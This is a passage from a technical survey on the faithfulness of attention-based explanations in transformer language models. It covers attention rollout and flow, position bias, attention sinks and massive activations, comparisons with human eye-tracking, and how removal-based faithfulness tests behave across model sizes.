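A token with many routes is not necessarily influential, because each route's weight is a product of L factors and most such products are tiny. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that the sum of these products, adjusted for residual connections, sets an upper limit on the output's sensitivity to an input token. The limit is looser for early tokens because they have more routes. Actual sensitivity may be lower than the limit, and the proof treats attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they change with the input.

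Attention flow uses the entries of ½A + ½I, the matrices that rollout multiplies, as connection capacities. A token's score is the largest flow from the token to the answer position that doesn't exceed any connection's capacity. A route whose two connections have capacities of 0.3 and 0.2 can carry 0.2, whereas rollout gives it 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. In a six-layer model without a mask, Abnar and Zuidema found that both methods' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the effect of blanking out a token, compared with 0.29 for raw last-layer attention.

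In a decoder, the mask gives early tokens an advantage unrelated to their content. Jin and colleagues isolate this advantage in Proposition 1 by giving every connection the same strength c, so any difference between tokens' scores must come from position.

Rollout adds up the products of the attention weights along all N routes. Each product is cᴸ, so the score is cᴸN. For attention flow, the token has D + 1 outgoing connections that can still lead to the answer, so at most c(D + 1) can leave it. All of this flow can reach the answer if one stream goes to each of the D + 1 positions in the first layer, stays at that position until the last layer, and then moves to the answer. No two streams share a connection, so the flow is exactly c(D + 1) in any model with at least two layers.

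RIFT, Jin and colleagues' method, scores each token by its best route alone. It treats 1/c as the resistance of a connection, adds the resistances along each route, and takes the inverse of the smallest total. If all connections are equal, every route has resistance L/c, so every token scores c/L.

| Score | Value with equal connections | Score 100 tokens back ÷ score of previous token, 28 layers | Same ratio, 126 layers |
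|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | cᴸN | about 10²⁶ | about 6 × 10⁶³ |
| Attention flow | c(D + 1) | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| RIFT | c/L | 1 | 1 |

Rollout's bias towards early tokens grows enormously with depth, while attention flow's bias does not increase beyond two layers.

Real attention weights are far from equal, and the weights each position gives out must sum to 1, so the ratios in the table do not describe any actual model. Jin and colleagues present the equal-strength network as a baseline that isolates structure. For real weights, they note that all flow must enter the answer position through the last layer, so a token's flow cannot exceed the total last-layer capacity from its position onwards. This limit is 1 for the first token and shrinks towards the end of the text. In one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the flow equalled this limit exactly, so the highlight listed the tokens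 in the order they appear in the text.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (*Attention Flows for General Transformers*, 2022) tried to remove the bias by dividing each flow by a position-dependent term, so that equal connections give every token the same score. This corrects for the network's structure but not necessarily for the way real weights interact with it. Jin and colleagues did not test the corrected version, but in their replacement experiments RIFT predicted the effects much better than standard rollout or flow.

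Path counting does not affect a mean of raw weights, a last-layer highlight or the weights of a single head, because these methods do not chain weights across layers. Their weakness is instead that they ignore the mixing of words in earlier layers.

### The drift towards the first token

With real weights, the mask gives early tokens a further advantage. The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, while every later position gives it some weight because softmax never produces an exact zero. When a highlight is computed by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, any share of attention that reaches the first token stays there, and each layer adds more.

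Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this process has only one possible end. As the number of layers t grows, the cumulative share of the first token approaches 1, whatever the text contains. The share of the token at position j, for j greater than 1, is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The limit falls exponentially with depth, and faster for later positions.

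The theorem covers networks with one head per layer and no residual connections, if the learned matrices stay bounded. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the drift but does not stop it. If all positions can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the drift is toward the prefix as a whole instead of the first token.

Positional encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, counteract the drift. ALiBi, one such encoding, subtracts m times the distance from each attention score, so each layer gives more weight to recent tokens. For a fixed number of layers L, Wu and colleagues found that the cumulative share of a token D places back is, up to constant factors, the number of routes N multiplied by e⁻ᵐᴰ. This share peaks roughly (L − 1)/(eᵐ − 1) places back, so the peak moves further back in deeper models even though every layer still favours nearby tokens. With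 m = 0.5, it is 42 tokens back in a 28-layer model and 193 tokens back in a 126-layer model. They obtained a similar result in a simplified two-dimensional case of rotary encoding, which most current models use.

The drift towards early tokens appears in the behaviour of small networks as well as in highlights. Wu and colleagues trained attention-only networks to retrieve a label from eight item–label pairs. The correct pair was equally likely to be in any position, but deeper networks still favoured earlier positions, whichever encoding they used. A highlight that favours early tokens may therefore be partly faithful, but it becomes misleading when it favours them much more than the model does.

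### How far residual connections soften the drift

Residual connections slow this drift. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, write each layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where λ is the share that comes from attention. Wu and colleagues' setting corresponds to λ = 1 and standard rollout to λ = 0.5.

For an illustration, suppose that every later position gives the first token a weight of 0.05 in every layer. The share that has not yet reached the first token then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.05λ per layer. The first token's share of the final highlight is as follows:

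| Attention's share λ | 28 layers | 80 layers | 126 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A constant λ only delays the collapse. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that the outcome in an infinitely deep network depends on the sum of λ over all layers. All the weight ends up on the first token if the sum is infinite, as it is for any constant λ above zero, but later tokens keep a share if λ shrinks fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

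They estimate λ for each layer from the lengths of the vectors involved:

λ = (‖X′‖ + ‖U‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖X′‖)

Here X is the residual stream before the attention block, U is what the block adds, and X′ is their sum. If X has length 10 and U has length 1 and is perpendicular to X, λ is about 0.05, a tenth of the value used in standard rollout.

They then compared the influence predicted by three versions of rollout with the influence measured in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured influence with gradients, averaged it at each position over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, and checked the gradient results against the effect of blanking out tokens. The error below is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one.

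| Model | Layers | Error with λ = 1 | Error with λ = 0.5 | Error with measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT, 7 billion | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| MPT, 30 billion | 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 30 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 28 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 64 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

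In the models with about 7 billion parameters, standard rollout, which gives the residual connection and attention equal weight, is slightly more accurate than rollout without a residual connection. This advantage disappears in the larger and deeper models, as the theory predicts if both versions have collapsed onto the first token. Standard rollout does get less accurate with size within the MPT and BLOOM families, but it was already so inaccurate at 7 billion parameters that it could not get much worse. With measured λ, the error does not tend to rise with size.

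Measured influence was often U-shaped, high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. The causal mask increases the influence of early tokens, while residual connections and positional encodings increase that of late ones. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a related profile for networks before training, with a tail weighted towards early tokens and a separate spike at the last token. If attention has a constant share λ in each of L layers, the spike has size (1 − λ)ᴸ. For λ = 0.5 and 28 layers this is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so standard rollout, which splits weight evenly between attention and the residual connection, gives almost no weight to the last token's direct route to the output.

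These errors concern average positions, not particular words. For MPT and BLOOM, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the positional encoding, and the predicted profile still matched closely. A rollout with measured λ can therefore assign the right amount of influence to the beginning, middle and end of a typical text without identifying which words mattered in a particular text.

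## Attention patterns measured in models of different sizes

In many single heads of trained decoders, nearly every position gives most of its weight to an attention sink, usually the first token, whatever the text is about. This pattern does not depend on multiplying matrices across layers. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. When they gave Llama 3 8B random tokens, 91 per cent of its heads had a sink on the first token by their measure, compared with 99 per cent for ordinary text.

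### How sinks form

When a head has nothing to copy, it can attend to a sink with little effect on its output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the start marker, a special token that many models place before the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream in the first case and very little in the second.

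The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while the mask keeps its vector independent of the rest of the text. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that this vector is far longer than other tokens' vectors from about the second layer on, but the keys and values computed from it are unusually short. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so its dot products with them are larger than those of other keys, even though it is short. Its short value vector keeps its contribution to the output small.

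A token needs only a moderately higher score than the others to receive most of a head's attention. If a text has 1,000 tokens and a head gives the first a score of 8 and all the others 0, the first token's weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 999), or about 0.75. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same score would give it a weight of only about 0.03, and it would need a score of about 12.6 to keep a weight of 0.75.

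A sink token's vector is very long because a few of its numbers are very large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these numbers massive activations. In one layer of Llama 2 7B they found at most four among about 40,000 numbers, the largest roughly 10,000 times the median. When they set the four to zero, mean accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Accuracy was 68.94 per cent when they instead set each to its average over many texts. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these numbers, even though they carry almost no information about the particular text.

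For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the attention sinks in Llama 2 7B are "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that what the heads copy from these two tokens adds up to nearly the same vector at every position, and to a similar one for other inputs. Highlighting tokens by attention weight would mark "Summer" and the full stop as the main reasons for the output, although their contribution is close to constant.

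Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested whether the first word itself attracts attention weight. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the average weight from later positions to the first position was 0.563 in the layers they studied. Erasing the first token's word vector left this at 0.561, while replacing its position vector with that of the second position reduced it to 0.017. When attention strongly highlights the first word in this model, the cause is therefore the word's position.

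Massive activations appear early at every size examined. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced them to layer 2 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that attention sinks begin in the layer right after the one that produces the massive activations. So only the first few layers of a large model are likely to be free of attention sinks.

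### Sinks in the Llama 3.1 family

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues expected attention sinks to grow stronger as models get larger. They took an earlier upper limit on how sensitive the output can be to one token, calculated by summing weighted routes through the layers, and extended it to models with several heads per layer. This limit rises with more layers, more heads and longer texts. Attention to a sink leaves less weight for other tokens, which slows the mixing of their information. In Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the vectors of other tokens much more when the researchers left out the start marker.

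They then counted sinks in the three Llama 3.1 models, using 170 prompts. For each head, the measure averages the weight that all positions give to the first token. The head counts as a sink head if this average exceeds a threshold ε, and the result is the percentage of heads that do:

sink measure = 100 × (number of heads with average weight on the first token > ε) / (number of heads)

With ε = 0.8, a head counts if its four positions give the first token attention weights of 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, because these average 0.85. A head with weights of 1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 does not count, because these average 0.775, even though most of its attention goes to the first token. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

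| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink measure, ε = 0.8 | Heads below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97 | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49 | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29 | about 3,500 |

The share of heads with a strong sink rises with model size, which dilutes an average over all heads. The number of heads without a strong sink also rises, so the higher share does not mean that larger models have fewer heads worth examining, although a head below the sink threshold is not necessarily informative.

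The 78.29 per cent figure is a share of heads, not of attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues separately report that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the start marker in the 405-billion-parameter model. The two numbers are close by coincidence. If 78 per cent of heads each gave the marker 0.81 of its attention and the rest gave it none, the marker would receive only 63 per cent.

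Three models provide only weak evidence of a trend. The measure rises by 27.5 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters and by only 4.8 points from 70 to 405 billion. The smaller second increase could be the start of a plateau, or one of the models could be unusual. Depth and width also change together, as they usually do within a model family.

Training settings also have large effects. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. With ε = 0.3, the sink measure was 15 without the penalty and 41 at one of the higher settings. They also found that lowering the learning rate to a quarter of its original value, with the same number of training steps, reduced the measure from 18 to 3. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues varied the length of the training texts while keeping the total amount of text the same. Their models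 of about 120 million parameters had almost no sinks after training on 128-token texts and many after training on longer ones.

The trend is less clear in other families. In their main text, Gu and colleagues report that only the Pythia models tend to have more sinks at larger sizes, but in an appendix they describe a rise with size within families generally. Their figures for Llama 2 fall slightly, from 92.47 at 7 billion parameters to 91.69 at 13 billion. They used a threshold of 0.3, at which Llama 3 8B already scores 99.02, so a larger model could score only slightly higher. The increase in Llama 3.1 is visible partly because it was measured with a strict threshold.

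### What leaving out the first token repairs

The simplest correction is to drop the first token from the highlight. In the earlier example "The film was not good", this raised the rank correlation from −0.4 to 0.2. The ranks without "The" show what changed:

| Token | Attention weight | Rank | Removal effect | Rank | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 4 |
| was | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 | 0 |
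| not | 0.08 | 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 4 |
| good | 0.12 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences now add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (4 × 15) = 0.2. Dropping the sink removes one large error unrelated to how the head ranked the other words. "Film" still ranks first, and "not", the decisive word, ranks only third. This correction cannot fix that ranking, the mixing of words in earlier layers, or the differences in vector length among the remaining tokens.

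When a highlight averages several heads, the scores depend on whether each head's weights are rescaled before averaging. Suppose an idle head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.04 to "film" and 0.01 to "not", while a working head gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Dropping the first token from the average leaves scores of 0.07 for "film" and 0.405 for "not". If each head's remaining weights are first rescaled to sum to 1, the scores become 0.46 and 0.54, because the idle head then counts as much as the working one. Without rescaling, the sink is useful because heads that put nearly all their weight on the first token hardly influence the rest of the highlight.

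Some models also have sinks beyond the first token, and these vary between models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on the first token alone in Llama 2 13B, and on the first token and the first full stop or line break in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 70B they also found them on other punctuation marks and on words such as "and" and "of". Correcting for the first token alone would therefore remove more of the problem in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 70-billion one, and someone comparing the two could mistake the leftover sinks for an effect of size on faithfulness. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the much smaller Phi-2 belongs to the same group as Llama 2 70B.

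In some models the first token is part of the user's text. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, as Shi and colleagues note, and its massive activations fall on whatever token comes first. If a prompt begins with "Not", dropping the first token could delete a word that decides the answer. Oh and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's massive activations were on the first full stop when there was no start marker, and moved to the marker when one was added.

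Deleting the start marker from the input is different from deleting it from the highlight, and can break the model. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always at the start of the input. When they left it out at test time, the prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A leave-one-out test would rank the marker as extremely important, and in a sense it is, but that doesn't show which words of the text led to the answer. Removal experiments therefore also have to exclude such tokens, or keep them in place throughout.

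### Designs with weak sinks or none

Gemma 7B has clear attention sinks, but Oh and colleagues observed none in its successors, the Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which may prevent massive activations from building up. Gemma 2 also differs from Gemma 7B in other ways, so this comparison does not show whether the rescaling is the cause.

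In a more controlled test, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a value between 0 and 1 without requiring the values to sum to 1, so a head can give every token almost no weight. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink measure fell from 45.11 to 2.46, while the prediction error rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In a smaller model, sinks returned when they made the sigmoid values sum to 1. In another test, they kept softmax but gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was zero. The heads used this key as their sink instead of the first token.

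Gated attention, published by Qiu and colleagues in 2025, adds a learned gate that can shrink a head's output, which gives the head another way to output almost nothing. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite it among the few designs reported to have little or no sink. They also cite a 2026 proof by Ran-Milo that ordinary softmax attention needs sinks for certain tasks in which the model must respond to a trigger. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B responds to a trigger in much the same way. The proof and the gated models are compatible if a head needs a way to output nothing and plain softmax provides it through the sink.

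Shi and colleagues weakened the attention sinks of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without removing them, and accuracy on a set of school science questions rose from 86.69 to 87.54 per cent. This small gain suggests that the strength of a sink is adjustable. Highlights based on raw attention weights could therefore look very different in two models of equal size and ability, depending on how their attention heads stay idle.

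### Likeness to human attention

Researchers can also compare a model's recorded attention with where people look. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, used eye-tracking data from 52 native and 56 non-native readers of English, who read five science articles one sentence at a time. For each sentence, they counted each reader's eye movements from each word back to earlier words. They then fitted a weighted combination of all the heads in each layer to these counts and kept the layer that fit best. The score is the share of variation the model explains, divided by the share that the average of the human readers explains. A score of 100 per cent means the model predicts a reader's eye movements as well as other readers do.

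| Model | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 774 million | 34.99% | 40.03% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 53.04% | 62.44% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 55.66% | 64.20% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 63.16% | 69.40% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 64.05% | 70.07% |

Larger models resemble human readers more and rely less on trivial patterns, such as attending to the previous word or the first word of the sentence. This is consistent with the growth of sinks in Llama 3.1 because Gao and colleagues left out the start marker, which absorbs most of the sink weight. Part of the increase in resemblance may come from the fitting, since more heads give the fit more freedom even if no single head becomes more human-like. A layer has 20 heads in this GPT-2 and 64 in the largest LLaMA, and the larger models also have more layers to choose from. A highlight that averages the heads equally might not show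 the same trend.

Even a consistent rise in the score with model size would be evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The score compares attention weights with human behaviour and doesn't measure whether the model's output depends on the words that receive the weight. A model could attend to the same words as a reader without using the information it copied from them.

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters a pattern task that people had solved while researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. The task is to continue a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". They found "novelty heads", which attend to the symbol that appears only once, and "repetition heads", which attend to the repeated ones. They compared each group's attention with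 human gaze, then removed heads in order and measured how much more accuracy fell than when they removed the same number of random heads.

| Group of heads | Mean correlation with human gaze | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty heads | 0.373 | at most 0.3 points |
| Repetition heads | −0.285 | 11.2 points |
| Heads that represent the abstract pattern | 0.054 | 20.7 points |
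| Heads chosen for their effect on the answer | 0.180 | 42.6 points |

The attention heads most like human gaze had the least effect on the models' answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent. A head's similarity to brain activity was not much better at predicting its effect on the answer. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.017 across the 17 models, although removing the most brain-like heads did somewhat more damage than removing random heads in 15 of them.

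Pinier and colleagues point out a weakness in the task. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the correct answer, and the similarity between novelty heads' attention and human gaze is concentrated in those patterns. People and heads may therefore be looking at the answer rather than the odd one out. This makes the result more important for attention highlights, because a heatmap of the novelty heads would mark the correct answer even though the model barely depends on those heads. The heads with the largest effect on the answer attended to the same symbol in these patterns, so where a head attends does not show whether the model depends on it. Other heads may have compensated when the novelty heads were removed, which would hide some of the novelty heads' importance. In eight further tests of Llama 3.1 70B, however, removing novelty heads was never clearly worse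 than removing random ones.

The correlation between novelty heads and gaze showed no sign of changing much with model size, ranging from 0.318 to 0.421 across all 17 models. The eye-tracking study found a steady rise. The difference may come from the task or from using selected heads instead of a fitted combination.

### Which attention weights can be read

All of these measurements come from models whose parameters are public. Companies that offer closed models return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights, so nobody outside such a company can compute an attention highlight for its models or check one that the company shows. The Llama 3.1 figures end at 405 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the pattern continues in the largest closed models.

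Attention weights can be hard to obtain from open models because fast attention programs such as FlashAttention calculate the weighted sums block by block and never store the full matrix of weights. Researchers who want the weights have to run a slower version or recompute the ones they need. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a single head has about 5 billion weights that the mask does not set to zero. At two bytes each, these take up 10 gigabytes, so all 16,128 heads of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 160 terabytes. A highlight that uses only the last position needs about 3 gigabytes for all heads. Rollout needs the weights for every position, so it would require about 1.3 terabytes even after averaging the heads in each layer. These memory requirements push researchers towards short texts or simple highlights in the largest models with the longest contexts.

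Some designs also lack a full set of comparable weights. In layers with local attention, a position can attend only to a window of recent tokens, so highlights from those layers cannot mark earlier tokens, even if information from them arrived through another layer. Linear attention replaces softmax with a calculation that needs less compute, and its weights may be negative or fail to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues had to create substitute scores to look for attention sinks in such models.

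Jamba has 52 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Only 4 of its 32 layers use attention. The others are Mamba layers, which carry a running state from token to token, somewhat as a BiLSTM does. Gu and colleagues found a sink measure of 88.48 in the attention layers of Jamba's first version, so having fewer attention layers did not make sinks less common. An attention highlight for Jamba leaves out the 28 Mamba layers, although they also move information between words.

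## How removal tests behave when the model gets larger

Removal tests can show whether the highlighted words caused an output, which recorded attention weights alone cannot. But the score depends on both the highlight and how the model responds to missing text, and that response may differ between a small model and a large one. A lower score for the larger model therefore does not necessarily mean that its highlights are worse.

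Whether explanations appear more faithful in larger models can also depend on the measure. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, describe a study by Heyen and colleagues that applied LIME to four DeBERTaV3 models with 22 to 304 million parameters. The explanations scored as more faithful in larger models on other measures but not on comprehensiveness, which Kamp and colleagues suspect is flawed.

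### Best and worst possible scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that models differ in the highest and lowest scores that any highlight could get. They used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which removes the N tokens of a text one at a time and averages the fall in the model's output:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [m(x) − m(x without the first i tokens in the ranking)]

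This average is a version of comprehensiveness if the test removes the most important tokens first, and a version of sufficiency if it removes the least important tokens first.

Two toy models illustrate the problem. Each reads four words and outputs the sum of their fixed contributions, which are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in model A and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in model B. Both output 1.0 for the full text. Because the contributions are known exactly, a highlight that ranks the words by contribution is perfect for either model.

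| Words removed | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model A scores lower only because it relies on more words. If the highlight for model B wrongly swaps the top two words, the falls become 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, averaging 0.775, so B's flawed highlight still scores higher than A's perfect one. If larger models rely on more words, as A does, their raw scores will be lower even when their highlights are perfect.

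Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the model's own limits:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for model A, and 0.35 and 0.90 for model B. Both perfect highlights now score 1, and the flawed one scores (0.775 − 0.35) / 0.55, or about 0.77.

The limits vary in real models too. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

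Edin and colleagues then checked how much normalisation changes rankings, using twelve models and eight explanation methods, including last-layer attention. The table gives Kendall's tau between the raw and normalised rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
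|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Raw scores are fairly safe for comparing attention with LIME within one model, but much less safe for comparing different models. Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, a method that traces contributions through all parts of the network, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB.

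All twelve models have between 66 and 124 million parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether the limits shift with size. Extending it to larger models would take a lot of computation. Checking every possible order of removal is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps a few promising orders at each step, and the number of model runs it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 512-token text took about 10 minutes with BERT. If the time rises in proportion to parameters, a model with 70 billion would need more than four days per text on the same hardware. Removing passages instead of tokens would make this manageable, because going from 512 tokens to 20 passages cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 650.

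### Text unlike the training data

When a word is removed, a model's confidence may fall because the word mattered or because the damaged text is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised this out-of-distribution objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, deletes the supposedly important inputs from the training data too, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. They trained five models for each explanation method and each amount removed, which is infeasible for a model with tens of billions of parameters. The result also describes the retrained models rather than the model being explained. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test's scores have a persistent "blurriness bias".

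Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the objection needs restating for a single trained model. In that case, the removal certainly caused the fall in confidence, but the size of the fall depends partly on arbitrary factors. Suppose BERT learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a test replaces the word with a mask token. The model never saw a mask while learning this task, so its output for the mask depends on things like its random starting parameters, and that output is part of every removal effect the test measures.

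The results also depend on the filler that replaces the removed words. When Hase and colleagues removed words from SST-2 inputs to ordinary BERT models, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors as the filler than with mask tokens. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that such tests favour words whose meaning is far from that of the filler.

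Hase and colleagues addressed this by also training the model on a damaged copy of each example, with 50 to 95 per cent of its words hidden and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered comprehensiveness, even though the models compared were the same size. The next table shows this for LIME, in percentage points. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, divide LIME's score by the best score that any of eight methods achieved for the same model. That best score is a rough estimate of the highest score possible.

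| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, training on damaged text | Share of best, ordinary | Share of best, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The raw scores fell on all five datasets, but LIME scored slightly higher relative to the ceiling on four of them. If damaged text affects larger models less, their raw scores could fall for the same reason, even if their explanations are no less faithful.

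It is less clear whether larger models cope better with damaged inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the inputs of five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or inserting irrelevant sentences. They trained a simple classifier to tell damaged from clean inputs using a model's internal vectors. On science questions, the classifier was nearly perfect for every model. At the first layer tested, its AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.952 for the smallest model and 0.965 to 0.969 for the others. Damage was therefore clearly detectable at every size, but the models come from different families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

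Other differences between models can look like effects of size. According to *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), models fine-tuned for one classification task are less affected by damaged input than off-the-shelf ones. Comparing a small fine-tuned classifier with a large general-purpose model would therefore not separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of size.

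Removing whole sentences does less damage than removing scattered words. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), a classifier could barely distinguish texts with missing sentences from intact ones, except when it used RoBERTa's vectors. Another option is to fill the gaps with generated text, which *Counterfactuals As a Means* found stays close to the tested models' training data. However, Hase and colleagues found that averaging over generated replacements often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best alternative did. One possible reason is that a fluent replacement can introduce evidence for a different answer.

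### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs proposed building the test into the model's original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that its importance scores predict what an intervention will do to the output, within a chosen tolerance ξ:

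|observed change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

A removal test is valid when the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, learns by filling in masked tokens, with anything from none to all of the text masked, so a masked word is a normal input for it. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and are not trained on masked text.

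*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) used an earlier version of this approach that takes less compute because it adds masked text only during fine-tuning. When every word was masked, ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common label. Models fine-tuned with masking did not have this problem and lost no accuracy on intact text, although some needed about twice as much training.

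Masked training ensures validity but not agreement. An attention weight of 0.3 does not correspond to any particular change in a logit, so an attention highlight cannot meet the agreement condition without a rule for converting weights into predicted changes. Steerling-8B's input scores measure the effect of masking each token, so agreement is automatic for single tokens but can still fail for groups. If either of two words is enough for an answer, masking one alone changes nothing, so the individual scores do not predict the large change from masking both.

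Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improved as they increased training compute a thousandfold. However, their measures assess human-readable concepts inside the model, not the faithfulness of input highlights. The method also does not help with existing models unless someone trains them further.

### Redundancy in the text

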